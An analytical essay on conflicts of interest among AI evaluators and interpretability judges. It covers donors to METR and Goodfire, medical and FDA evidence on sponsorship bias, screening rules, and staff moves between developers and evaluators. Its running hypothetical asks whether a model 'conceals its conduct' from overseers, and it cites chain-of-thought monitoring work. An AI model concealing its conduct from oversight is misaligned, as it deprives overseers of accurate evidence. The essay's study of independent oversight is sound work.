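Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the $124 million round in which Moskovitz invested. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported MATS, Epoch and METR. He gave Epoch another $600,000 in his own name in January 2025. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested in that round, and Schmidt Sciences, which he founded with his wife, supports Epoch and METR. Both men invested in 2021 and may since have sold or given away their shares, so a body would have to ask them what they hold now.

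Anthropic's staff and founders may soon matter more than any of these donors. All seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, but the pledges aren't legally binding. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and expects Coefficient to be one of the two main channels for the money. Berger rejects the suggestion that Coefficient is the "Anthropic Foundation". Still, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Coefficient now invites donors who want to give over $250,000 a year to join funds for particular causes, including AI safety.

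These pooled funds would make tracing harder. About 80% of the money Coefficient grants now comes from Good Ventures, so a body can guess that source for any given grant and will probably be right. If several hundred Anthropic employees pay into an AI safety fund, the published record of a grant might list only the fund. For a body to trace the money, Coefficient would have to disclose how much of each fund came from people with shares in a developer, which it could do without naming anyone.

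The other main channel is the OpenAI Foundation. After OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the foundation held about 26% of the company and kept the power to appoint its board. That gives it control of OpenAI, whereas Good Ventures is a small shareholder in Anthropic with no known control over the company. In a dispute involving OpenAI, a judge should therefore treat a grant from the foundation much like a payment from OpenAI itself. The foundation has made "AI resilience" one of its main areas, so it could well fund people who would otherwise be good candidates.

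### Where METR's $71 million came from

METR is the evaluator developers use most visibly, and its funding has attracted the most suspicion. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. According to CNBC, the contributions it received in 2024 totaled $13.6 million.

The announcement doesn't name the donors behind the $71 million. METR's general list of supporters includes the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The list gives no amounts and ends with "many others", so it isn't publicly clear how much of the new money came from any single donor.

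The viral report by the Substack writer Kevin Bass, which Protos covered, claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through Good Ventures and Coefficient. Neither appears on METR's list. METR's predecessor did receive about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, which credits METR with deliberately moving away from that source. METR's links to Anthropic through Tallinn and Schmidt are better documented, but critics mostly overlooked them. Protos also converts the $71 million to an annual rate of $142 million, which is misleading because donors often commit money over several years and a good half-year of fundraising may not be repeated.

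METR has tightened its funding rules. Elizabeth Barnes, its founder, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of developers, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and their donations made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It also takes no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" from them and discloses that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

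The rule has gaps. It doesn't mention former employees, who may still own shares, or outside investors such as Tallinn. METR also accepts grants from pooled funds. If an employee paid into one of these and the fund's managers chose METR on their own, the donation wouldn't have been at the employee's direction.

If METR refused money from everyone with a stake in an AI developer, it might have very few donors left. Jane Street bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt exchange FTX in 2024, so even a gift from a trader could be tied to a developer. University endowments and pension funds increasingly own stakes in these companies too. A body like METR needs a cut-off, and a sensible one is the stake's share of the donor's wealth. A holding worth 1% of a foundation's assets is unlikely to affect its grants, but one worth 40% might.

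### Goodfire's owners

Goodfire is the most important company to trace because interpretability is its whole business. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is also a large investor in Anthropic, led the round. A later round, in February 2026, valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, and an appointing body would need to ask how much of the company Anthropic owns today.

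This tie affects many people. The September 2025 headcount lists 82 interpretability researchers outside Anthropic, and 29 of them, more than a third, work at Goodfire. The true share is lower because the headcount is incomplete, but Goodfire would still be one of the first places to look for a body that needed judges quickly.

Because Anthropic owns a small stake in Goodfire, a Goodfire judge in a dispute about a Claude model would be assessing one of her employer's owners. The stake needn't give Anthropic any influence over what Goodfire's researchers conclude, since a small investor usually has few rights and Goodfire's reputation depends on its results being right. OpenAI has also chosen Goodfire as an assessor. In a dispute about one of its models, OpenAI might suspect the judge of favoring a finding that the model conceals its conduct, because that finding would help Anthropic. Goodfire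 also sells interpretability tools, so it benefits whenever such tools appear to work.

### Whether sponsorship changes findings

The strongest evidence that money affects research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results on whether the treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions overall (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favoured a treatment, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would report favourable results and 67 would reach favourable conclusions.

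The review also compared the studies on the usual markers of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did no worse on these, and they did better on blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment). So the bias probably came from elsewhere. A sponsor might compare its drug with a low dose of a rival drug, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often.

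A judge in Northfield's dispute would face similar choices. If she suppresses random features for comparison, she has to decide how many to use and how strongly to suppress them, and several answers are defensible. If she slightly prefers one outcome, she can pick the setting that favours it, perhaps without noticing, and a reviewer would not call it an error.

Selection can bias the published evidence even if every judge is honest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, before it released Llama 4. Simulations by Singh and colleagues (2025) showed that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. Similarly, if Northfield privately consulted five judges and cited only the most favourable, the public would see one sincere opinion and draw the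 wrong conclusion from it.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also includes a simulation of evaluator capture, but the results are inconclusive. In 30 runs with simple rule-following agents, giving evaluators a commercial business model slightly increased market concentration, though the difference could easily have been due to chance. In two runs with language models as the agents, concentration fell. Market concentration is also a very indirect measure of whether an evaluator slants its findings.

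The medical evidence applies best to a judge whom Northfield pays, and much less well to one whose grant comes from a foundation with shares in Northfield. A drug company that sponsors a trial often designs it and always has a product to sell. A foundation that gives a university group three years of general support doesn't choose the group's controls and may never hear about the dispute.

### Donors who want risks found

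The stronger defense of the philanthropic money is that these donors fund safety research because they think AI is dangerous, so they want their grantees to find problems. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took an interest in AI safety about ten years ago, when most people found the subject strange. Anthropic didn't exist then, so the shares can't explain the interest. Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter that asked developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months, which an investor who cared only about his returns would have been unlikely to do.

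There is some evidence that grantees act accordingly. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers on their safety practices. SaferAI has downgraded Anthropic three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, but has consistently ranked it first. A critic could take the ranking as favouritism and a defender could point to the downgrades, but neither can know what scores SaferAI would have given with different funding.

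The reply is convincing about developers in general but less so about Anthropic. A donor can believe that AI is dangerous and also that Anthropic is the developer most likely to handle it well. Such a donor would welcome a finding of concealment at a rival, but might be unhappy with the same finding at Anthropic and, in good faith, ask for a second opinion.

Donors seem unlikely to influence a judge by threatening to cut off a grant. The donor would have to hear of the verdict, object to it and act on it. If each step has a one-in-five chance, the judge faces a risk of less than 1%, which is too small to worry most people. A donor's initial choice of whom to fund probably matters more. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of a safety project that Coefficient turned down, who described the field as "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them." His point is plausible,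 though as a rejected applicant he is hardly neutral. Over ten years, a dominant funder can fill a field with capable people who share its outlook, without asking any of them to change a result.

### Which verdict each tie favours

Different funding ties can bias a judge towards different verdicts. In Northfield's case, a verdict of concealment blocks the release and a verdict of artefact allows it.

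| Tie | Verdict it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from Northfield | Artefact | The judge may hope for more work |
| Free credits or model access from Northfield | Artefact | Northfield can withdraw them |
| Shares in Northfield | Artefact, usually | A release brings in revenue, though a later scandal could cost more |
| Shares in a rival | Concealment | A delay at Northfield helps the rival |
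| Grant from a safety donor with no stake in any developer | Concealment | The donor expects AI to be dangerous |
| Grant from a safety donor with shares in Northfield | Unclear | The donor's beliefs and holdings pull in opposite directions |
| Grant to develop interpretability methods | Concealment | The verdict would show that the methods catch real problems |

People who worry about capture usually think of the first three rows. The rows that favour concealment get less attention but probably describe more of the candidates, because much of the independent money for interpretability comes from people who expect it to reveal dangers. Northfield's second team could reasonably object to a panel made up entirely of such candidates, even if no developer had ever funded any of them.

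A body might try to balance its judges' financial ties, for example by pairing a judge who once took fees from Northfield with one whose income comes from safety grants. This could help if the two check each other's controls. But if each votes for the verdict her funding favours, the pairing fails because the third member decides the case alone.

A candidate can also be acceptable in one dispute and unacceptable in another. A researcher with a large Coefficient grant has an indirect tie to Anthropic, but no comparable tie to Google DeepMind. A body that rejected everyone with any entry in the table would probably lose all five of its original candidates. If it considers only ties to the developer in dispute, it may keep two or three.

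## Screening candidates for conflicts of interest

Rejecting every candidate with a financial tie could leave Northfield's case without a judge, but accepting everyone who fills in a disclosure form might mean appointing someone who would lose money from her own verdict. Research funders, universities and drug regulators have spent decades avoiding both extremes, and most of their methods also apply to interpretability. The main difference is that these institutions can usually replace someone they exclude.

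### The screening procedure

Screening starts with a declaration from each candidate. UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, gives its panellists three steps in its *Declaration of interests guidance for assessors reviewers and panellists*: recognise any private, personal or commercial interest that might cause a conflict, disclose it, and then eliminate or manage it. People leave out ties they think are harmless, so the form should list the ones to declare. These include shares and options, free use of models, job applications, the holdings of any foundation that funds the candidate, partners and close friends at a developer, and anything the candidate has already written about the disputed finding.

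People who apply to UKRI for funding can also report conflicts they know of. Both of Northfield's teams could likewise report ties that a candidate forgot. Neither team should get a veto, though, since it could use one to remove the judge most likely to find a fault in its work.

The body then classifies each tie by kind and size. The kind matters because a fee from Northfield and a share in its rival could bias a judge in opposite directions. For shares, a rough measure of size is the value of the holding multiplied by the percentage the verdict might move the price. Suppose a former employee holds $400,000 of Northfield shares, and a verdict of concealment would block a release and lower their value by 5%. She would lose $20,000. A statistician with $50,000 in an index fund might have 4% of it, or $2,000, in a rival's parent company. If those shares rose by 5% on the news, he would gain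 $100. Nobody knows the true percentages, but the former employee's interest is 200 times the statistician's in this example, and no reasonable guess would make the two equal.

Universities have rules to stop large financial interests from looking small. MIT (2025) adds together everything a researcher receives from one entity, including pay, shares and sponsored travel, so three modest benefits from Northfield would count as one larger benefit. US rules for publicly funded health research also count what a researcher's spouse and dependent children own. Anivive's *Financial Conflict of Interest Policy* (2026), which restates those rules for a drug company's staff, treats an interest in a listed company as significant if shares and the past year's pay together exceed $5,000. In a private company, any shares are significant. The same distinction makes sense for AI, because private shares are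 hard to value and sell.

Next, the body decides whether to exclude the candidate, limit her role or simply disclose the tie. MIT requires its researchers to eliminate some conflicts but can often manage others so that the research continues. A judge could eliminate a conflict by ending a consultancy. If she can't, the body could manage it by letting her run experiments but not vote. Both MIT and UKRI tell their researchers that having a conflict doesn't imply wrongdoing. This reassurance matters because candidates who expect to be treated as suspects will declare less.

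The body should publish the ties, its decision on each one and its reasons before the judges start work, while it can still replace someone. It should include the reasons because a list of ties alone doesn't show readers whether anyone considered them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, similarly lists potential conflicts of interest among the minimum that evaluators should report.

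Last, the body has to review its decisions when the facts change. A judge might receive a job offer from a rival halfway through a two-month case, or her main funder might invest in Northfield. The body should ask every judge to report changes within a few days, and ask again just before the vote. It should also have a reserve judge ready, or it will be tempted to overlook a late conflict to keep the case going.

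### Rules that already exist for AI evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has published AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations follow voluntarily. It sets minimum operating conditions and lists questions about how an evaluation took place and the evaluator's conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues say the required disclosures include financial dependence on the developer, and they also cite AEF-1 for the principle that payment should not depend on the result.

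The answers from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, show how useful these questions can be. SecureBio, whose own assessment principles expand on AEF-1, tested OpenAI's Astra model before its release. NPR reports that SecureBio disclosed an agreed testing period of five business days, while AEF-1 describes 20 or more as often necessary. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then got only four days. A reader who knows this will give a clean result less weight. But the disclosure didn't get SecureBio more time. Similarly, a question about shares can reveal a conflict without settling whether the shareholder should serve.

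Brundage and colleagues propose conflict-of-interest rules for auditors. A lead auditor should hold no direct equity in the company she audits and should disclose indirect holdings, such as index funds. Everyone else on the audit may hold shares but must disclose them. If a long cooling-off period would exclude too many people, a recent employee of a frontier developer could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question. The auditors should justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

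Banning only the leader from holding direct equity makes sense for a team with one person in charge. But on a panel of five voting judges, the chair's vote counts no more than anyone else's, so the ban should cover all five.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that, under the subcontractor rule, the lead auditor could be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. This could happen on a Northfield panel without bad faith. If a former employee is the only person who understands Northfield's tools, the voting members may just adopt her conclusions. The voting members could guard against this by giving her written questions to answer and rerunning a sample of her experiments themselves. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

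Brundage and colleagues also want audit firms to avoid depending on any one client. Other fields often cap a client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but they doubt that these figures suit AI because there are so few frontier developers. An evaluator that earns all its income in equal parts from six developers gets 16.7% from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to get below 15%, and eleven to get below 10%. Income from other work would also lower each developer's share, but the evaluator might need a lot of it. If Northfield pays $2 million of an evaluator's $10 million income, the evaluator has to earn another $3.3 million elsewhere to lower Northfield's share to 15%. A consultancy the size of Accenture would easily stay under either limit, whatever other business it does with the developer.

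A limit on fees also misses unpaid relationships. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring systems between October 2025 and November 2026. People who work together this often may come to trust each other more than the evidence justifies, a risk accountants call a familiarity threat.

Unlike METR, Apollo Research generally asks developers to pay the market rate for its work, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It won't accept payment that depends on the outcome, or any separate grant or investment from a company it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a developer must recuse themselves from evaluating it. For a screener, a market-rate fee is easier to quantify than the free access METR receives, but METR doesn't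 rely on developers to pay it.

Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, provides for outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances by experts without major conflicts of interest. How strict this condition is depends on what counts as major, and a company shouldn't be the only one to decide that about its own reviewers. METR, which reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report, has free use of Anthropic's models, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that is a major conflict.

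### Shares that a judge can't sell

A candidate with shares in a listed company can usually sell them within a day. Northfield is private, so its former employee can't sell on an open market. Selling shares in a private company commonly requires the company's consent, and staff may have to wait until the company arranges a sale to approved investors. Brundage and colleagues note that this makes it hard for former employees to sell at short notice.

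Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, held shares in OpenAI, her former employer. She wrote that she would have sold them sooner, but that opportunities came up only intermittently. OpenAI didn't let her donate the shares, give them to another employee or put them in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for charity. In September 2021 she instead made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity.

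A pledge like this reduces the conflict without removing it. For the former Northfield employee, it would cut her personal stake from $400,000 to $80,000, so a 5% fall in the price would cost her $4,000 instead of $20,000. But the charity would lose the other $16,000, and she would presumably choose one she cares about. A blind trust, in which a trustee manages someone's assets without telling her what he buys or sells, doesn't help, because she knows the trustee can't sell the shares either.

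Northfield could solve the problem by buying the shares back, but it could then choose its own judges by buying quickly from the former employees it trusted and slowly from the others. A developer that wants its former staff to be eligible should commit in advance to buy back shares from anyone an outside body appoints, at a price set by a fixed formula. A stock-market listing would also help eventually, though newly listed companies typically bar their staff from selling for about the first six months.

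### What METR disclosed

METR has disclosed its ties to AI companies more frankly than most organisations in the field, in a statement that NPR quotes. It listed its free use of the companies' models and its work with non-public models as reasons to stay on cordial terms with the companies. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people directly involved in the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with AI company staff. METR's policy is to mitigate conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, so these were presumably the ones it couldn't remove or chose to accept.

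A theft gives some idea of how much free use of models METR gets. METR (2026) reported that an attacker stole a key for publicly available models and, over three weeks, used about $600,000 in credits that a developer had given METR for free. The thief, not METR, used these credits, but the theft shows that the free allowance could cover about $200,000 of use a week. A screener should find out how much each developer gives METR in a year and how METR would manage without it. For public models, the appointing body can remove the conflict simply by paying for whatever the judge uses on the case.

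Conflicts over access to unreleased models need a different remedy. METR argued in an older statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and access commitments, which METR didn't yet have. If Northfield had promised METR in writing two more years of access, it couldn't punish an unwelcome verdict by withdrawing access next month. Without such a promise, a METR employee could still serve on the panel, but she shouldn't chair it.

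The shared building is the easiest item to manage. The screener should ask whether anyone from Northfield works there. If so, the judge can work somewhere else until the case ends, which also protects confidential material. If several years of lunches with people from the companies have shaped how the judge thinks about interpretability, moving won't undo that, and the best protection is to have other people on the panel who haven't had that regular contact.

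"Close personal relationships" needs the most follow-up, because the phrase could cover a spouse or an old college friend, at any company. The screener should exclude a judge whose husband works at Northfield, because his salary and shares are part of her household's income. The screener should also exclude a close friend of someone on either of Northfield's two teams, since the verdict will embarrass one team or the other. A friendship with someone in Northfield's sales department or at another company is probably acceptable if disclosed. METR has good reason not to publish the names of its staff's partners, but it could give them to a screener in confidence. The screener could then publish only the kind of relationship and the decision.

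Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and used to work in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies in their careers. He is surely right about many of them, but a screener can accept that kind of contact without accepting a much closer tie, such as marriage.

### Waivers at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced the same shortage of independent experts for much longer. Its advisory committees are panels of outside specialists who vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The agency makes the final decision and often follows their advice. Federal law generally bars committee members from matters that affect their own finances, but the FDA can grant a waiver if its need for a member's expertise outweighs the conflict, and it publishes these waivers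 before the meeting. Congress limited the number of waivers in 2007 and dropped the limit in 2012, after complaints that the FDA was struggling to fill seats.

A February 2005 vote on the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, which research had linked to heart attacks, shows the risk. A committee of 32 voted 17 to 15 that Vioxx could return to the market and 17 to 13 that Bextra could stay. *The New York Times* reported in *10 Voters on Panel Backing Pain Pills Had Industry Ties* (2005) that ten members had consulted for the drugs' makers in recent years. Those ten had voted 9 to 1 for each drug. Without them, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against Vioxx and 12 to 8 against Bextra.

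The case was probably unusual. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined earlier meetings, from 2001 to 2004, and found that removing the votes of members with conflicts would have made the results somewhat less favourable to the drugs but wouldn't have changed which side had the majority. Conflicts are most dangerous when a vote is close, and an interpretability dispute that reaches an outside panel is likely to be close.

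In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 committee members between 1997 and 2011, separating different kinds of tie. Compared with members who had no ties, members with financial interests only in the company seeking approval (the sponsor) had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had 4.97 times the odds. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, which Pham-Kanter couldn't distinguish from no effect.

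These figures are odds. In terms of probability, if a member with no ties would vote for the sponsor half the time, a member with a financial interest only in the sponsor would do so about 60% of the time, a member of the sponsor's advisory board about 83%, and a member with ties to several firms about 54%.

The results don't quite support the conclusion that a judge who has worked for every company is nearly as good as one who has worked for none. The reported p-value (0.48) implies a plausible range of about 0.8 to 1.75 for members with several ties, which includes the 1.49 for members tied only to the sponsor. The advisory-board result is stronger, with a range of roughly 1.6 to 15, but that range is too wide to tell how large the effect is. The study is also observational, so it can't rule out that companies invite people onto their boards because those people already like their drugs.

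A ruling against one drug maker also helps its rivals more reliably than a ruling against one AI developer might. If a committee rejects one company's painkiller, the makers of other painkillers gain. But if a panel finds that Northfield's model conceals its conduct, regulators may ask whether the rivals' models do too. A consultant with fees from all the developers might then prefer to call the evidence an artefact, to protect the whole industry. A screener should still prefer a candidate with modest fees from three developers to an adviser who works only for Northfield, mainly because of the advisory-board result.

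### How disclosure can make advice worse

Waivers rely on disclosure, which is meant to let readers allow for a judge's bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment that gives reason to doubt that readers can do this. Some participants estimated how much money was in a jar of coins, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others, the advisers, got a better look and suggested an estimate. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others did when the estimator guessed too high. The researchers told the estimators about this conflict for half of the advisers who had it.

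On average, the advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. The estimators did discount the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Disclosure therefore made their estimates worse and earned the advisers more money. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why the advisers exaggerated more. They may have expected the estimators to discount their advice, and they may have felt it was acceptable to exaggerate to someone who had been warned.

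A judge on the Northfield panel seems unlikely to exaggerate as much as the advisers in the coin-jar experiment, because she has a reputation to protect, four colleagues will read her work, and other experts can check some of it. The estimators' mistake, misjudging how much to discount a conflicted person's advice, is more likely to recur. A minister or journalist who reads that a judge once took $15,000 from Northfield can't tell whether to discount her opinion by 2% or 50%. The appointing body can judge that better, so it should exclude anyone whose tie calls for a large discount rather than leave readers to adjust for it.

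Requiring disclosure can also discourage conflicts before anyone gives advice. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts often avoided them when they could. A candidate who knows that the body will publish her ties might end a small consultancy before she applies. This won't help if she holds shares that she can't sell.

### Twelve candidates for Northfield

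The two rules below give very different results for the same candidates. Suppose a body wants to choose a panel of five for the Northfield dispute from twelve candidates. Four have worked on a frontier model's internals, six have used the disputed methods on open-weight models, and two come from neighbouring fields.

The strict rule excludes anyone who owns shares in a frontier developer, or who has received money or free services in the past five years from a frontier developer or from a donor with shares in one. Candidates are also excluded if a member of their household or their employer has any of these ties. Shares held through pensions and index funds don't count, because otherwise almost nobody would pass.

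Under the graded rule, people can't vote if they have a direct financial interest in the outcome, including through their household or their employer's owners. Northfield's own advisers and people who have already announced their verdict can't vote either. Someone without a vote can still help if the panel can't easily find their skills elsewhere, which is a weaker form of the FDA's reasoning. Candidates with smaller ties can vote, and the body discloses those ties.

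| Candidate | Experience | Relevant tie | Strict rule | Graded rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former Northfield researcher | Frontier | Left last year, holds $400,000 of its shares | Out | Helps, no vote |
| Former rival researcher | Frontier | Left a rival three years ago and sold all his shares | Out | Votes |
| Non-profit evaluator | Frontier | Employer gets free credits from Northfield worth 1.5% of its budget | Out | Votes |
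| Interpretability company employee | Frontier | A rival owns part of her employer, which sells interpretability tools | Out | Helps, no vote |
| Professor with a foundation grant | Open-weight | Northfield shares make up 2% of the foundation's assets | Out | Votes |
| Professor who consults | Open-weight | Past fees of $15,000 each from Northfield and two rivals | Out | Votes |
| Northfield adviser | Open-weight | Sits on Northfield's advisory board and no other | Out | Out |
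| Postdoctoral researcher | Open-weight | Her partner works at Northfield | Out | Out |
| Outspoken critic | Open-weight | No financial tie, but has called the finding an obvious artefact | In | Out |
| University lecturer | Open-weight | None; government grants only | In | Votes |
| Statistician | Neighbouring field | An index fund | In | Votes |
| Neuroscientist | Neighbouring field | Grant from a safety donor with no stake in any developer | In | Votes |

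The strict rule leaves four people, which is one too few for the panel. It also removes all four candidates with frontier experience. Only two of the remaining candidates have trained a probe, and one of them, the critic, made up his mind before he saw the evidence. The body could appoint the other three as a smaller panel. Nobody could accuse them of having been bought, but the lecturer would have to judge Northfield's experiments almost alone, and either team could dismiss an unwelcome verdict as a beginner's mistake.

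Under the graded rule, seven people can vote, two of whom have frontier experience, and two more can help without voting. The non-profit evaluator and the professor who consults have small but direct ties to Northfield. The body can fill the panel without them, so it should keep them as reserves. That leaves the former rival researcher, the professor with a foundation grant, the lecturer, the statistician and the neuroscientist. The lecturer should be chair because she knows the methods and has no ties.

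The other two specialists then get limited jobs. The former Northfield researcher answers written questions about Northfield's tools but doesn't see the panel's drafts, because she could lose $20,000 if they point to concealment. The employee of the interpretability company can build the control tests, but the former rival researcher chooses which ones to run and repeats a sample of them, because the company would benefit from a finding of concealment. The company's position is like Goodfire's in a dispute about an OpenAI model.

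The graded rule makes the panel look less independent. A newspaper could truthfully report that three of the five judges had received money from the AI industry or from donors concerned about AI. The body would have to answer with distinctions that most readers have never thought about, such as whether a foundation has 2% or 40% of its assets in Northfield. The rule also gives the body more discretion, and standards that depend on discretion tend to loosen over time. After accepting a donor with 2% of its assets in Northfield, the body may next have to consider one with 6%. Publishing the cut-off before seeing any names would help.

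Northfield's second team might complain that the panel leans towards finding concealment. The neuroscientist's funder expects AI to be dangerous, and the former rival researcher may still have some loyalty to his old colleagues. The complaint is fair, but those two can't decide a vote by themselves. The body could also publish each judge's vote and recount without the members who have ties, as the *Times* did with the painkiller committee. That would leave only the lecturer and the statistician. If both agree with the majority, the ties probably didn't decide the case. If they are the minority in a 3 to 2 split, the body should ask for more experiments before anyone relies on the verdict.

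A simpler compromise would keep the strict rule but apply it only to ties with Northfield. Six people would pass, including two with frontier experience. But one of those two works for a company partly owned by a rival, and the six also include the critic. Excluding both would leave the panel one person short again.

The mix of ties is invented, so a real list could be better or worse. But even under the graded rule, the former rival researcher is the only candidate who has frontier experience, a vote and no current tie to any developer. If he declined, or if a cooling-off period of more than three years excluded him, the body would have to call on the non-profit evaluator, whose employer gets free credits from Northfield.

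## Handling moves between developers, evaluators and government

The former rival researcher on Northfield's panel left his old company three years ago. If he had left last month, or hoped to join Northfield next spring, the body would have to consider his appointment more carefully. A judge who came from a developer may favour it, out of loyalty or because she still sees its work as her old colleagues do. A judge who hopes to join a developer may avoid offending it. Loyalty probably fades with time, but the hope of a job gets stronger as an offer approaches, so a rule that limits one bias may not limit the other.

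Past employment can also turn someone against a company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "can almost dictate terms" to the people who evaluate them. Few people would suspect him of going easy on OpenAI, but the company might reasonably object to him as a judge.

Shared assumptions can also bias judges who have never changed jobs, and a list of past employers won't reveal them.

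### Moves on the public record

The table lists ten people who have moved between developers, evaluators and government institutes, or from one evaluator to another. Each case comes from a staff biography, an announcement, an author list or a published criticism. These sources make senior people and disputed cases the easiest to find, so the list can't show how common such moves are or which direction is more common. Being listed is not evidence that a person slanted a finding.

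| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Barnes | OpenAI | METR, as founder |
| Tom Cunningham | OpenAI | METR |
| Luke Hewitt | Consulting for OpenAI | Co-author of a Transluce report |
| Tom McGrath | Google DeepMind's interpretability team | Goodfire, as chief scientist |
| Lee Sharkey | Apollo Research | Goodfire |
| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI, then Google DeepMind | UK AI Security Institute, as chief scientist |
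| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute, as chief technology officer |
| Mikita Balesni | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
| Tomek Korbak | UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI |
| Paul Christiano | US AI Safety Institute | Board of the OpenAI Foundation |

Only McGrath and Sharkey are known mainly for interpretability. Sharkey was still at Apollo when he led the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

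Balesni and Korbak moved from evaluators to a developer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper on reading the reasoning that models write out before they answer, lists them as lead authors and gives their employers as Apollo and the UK institute. By October 2026 both were at OpenAI, which dismissed them that month, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. They believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, it would be odd to assume that both men had become lenient toward the company.

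Christiano has worked in all three kinds of organisation. He was a researcher at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He later led AI safety work at the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the company, counts him as one of two members of the foundation's 11-person board who don't also sit on the company's board. Although his seat is meant to make the board more independent, it disqualifies him as a judge of OpenAI's models, because a director has a duty to the organisation.

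Some of these moves escaped AEF-1's conflict-of-interest form, which asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". As Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out, someone who left the company last week can truthfully answer no. He gives three examples:

- Cunningham worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention his recent job there.
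- Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to the system card for GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

Cunningham's old job could have made him lenient or harsh. *WIRED* reported in December 2025 that he had told colleagues as he left that OpenAI's economic research was drifting towards advocacy, which does not suggest misplaced loyalty. Hewitt had contributed to the safety work on a model he later helped to evaluate, and people can be reluctant to find fault with a project they worked on, even if they are indifferent to the company. The job talks raise the most serious concern, because Anthropic could still decide whether to hire the evaluator.

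Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own published disclosures, which told readers more than the yes-or-no question required. His criticism is therefore fairer as a criticism of the form than of METR. He goes too far in calling the evaluations "clearly captured", since none of his examples shows that a tie changed a result. But the form does have a gap, and it is easy to close. PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months. A similar question would reveal Cunningham's job and that of the former rival researcher on Northfield's panel, who left 36 months ago. A separate question should cover any discussions of future work, including informal ones.

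According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore can't check whether an evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic chose the interpretation more favorable to the company. The job talks would matter much less in a report whose experiments anyone could repeat.

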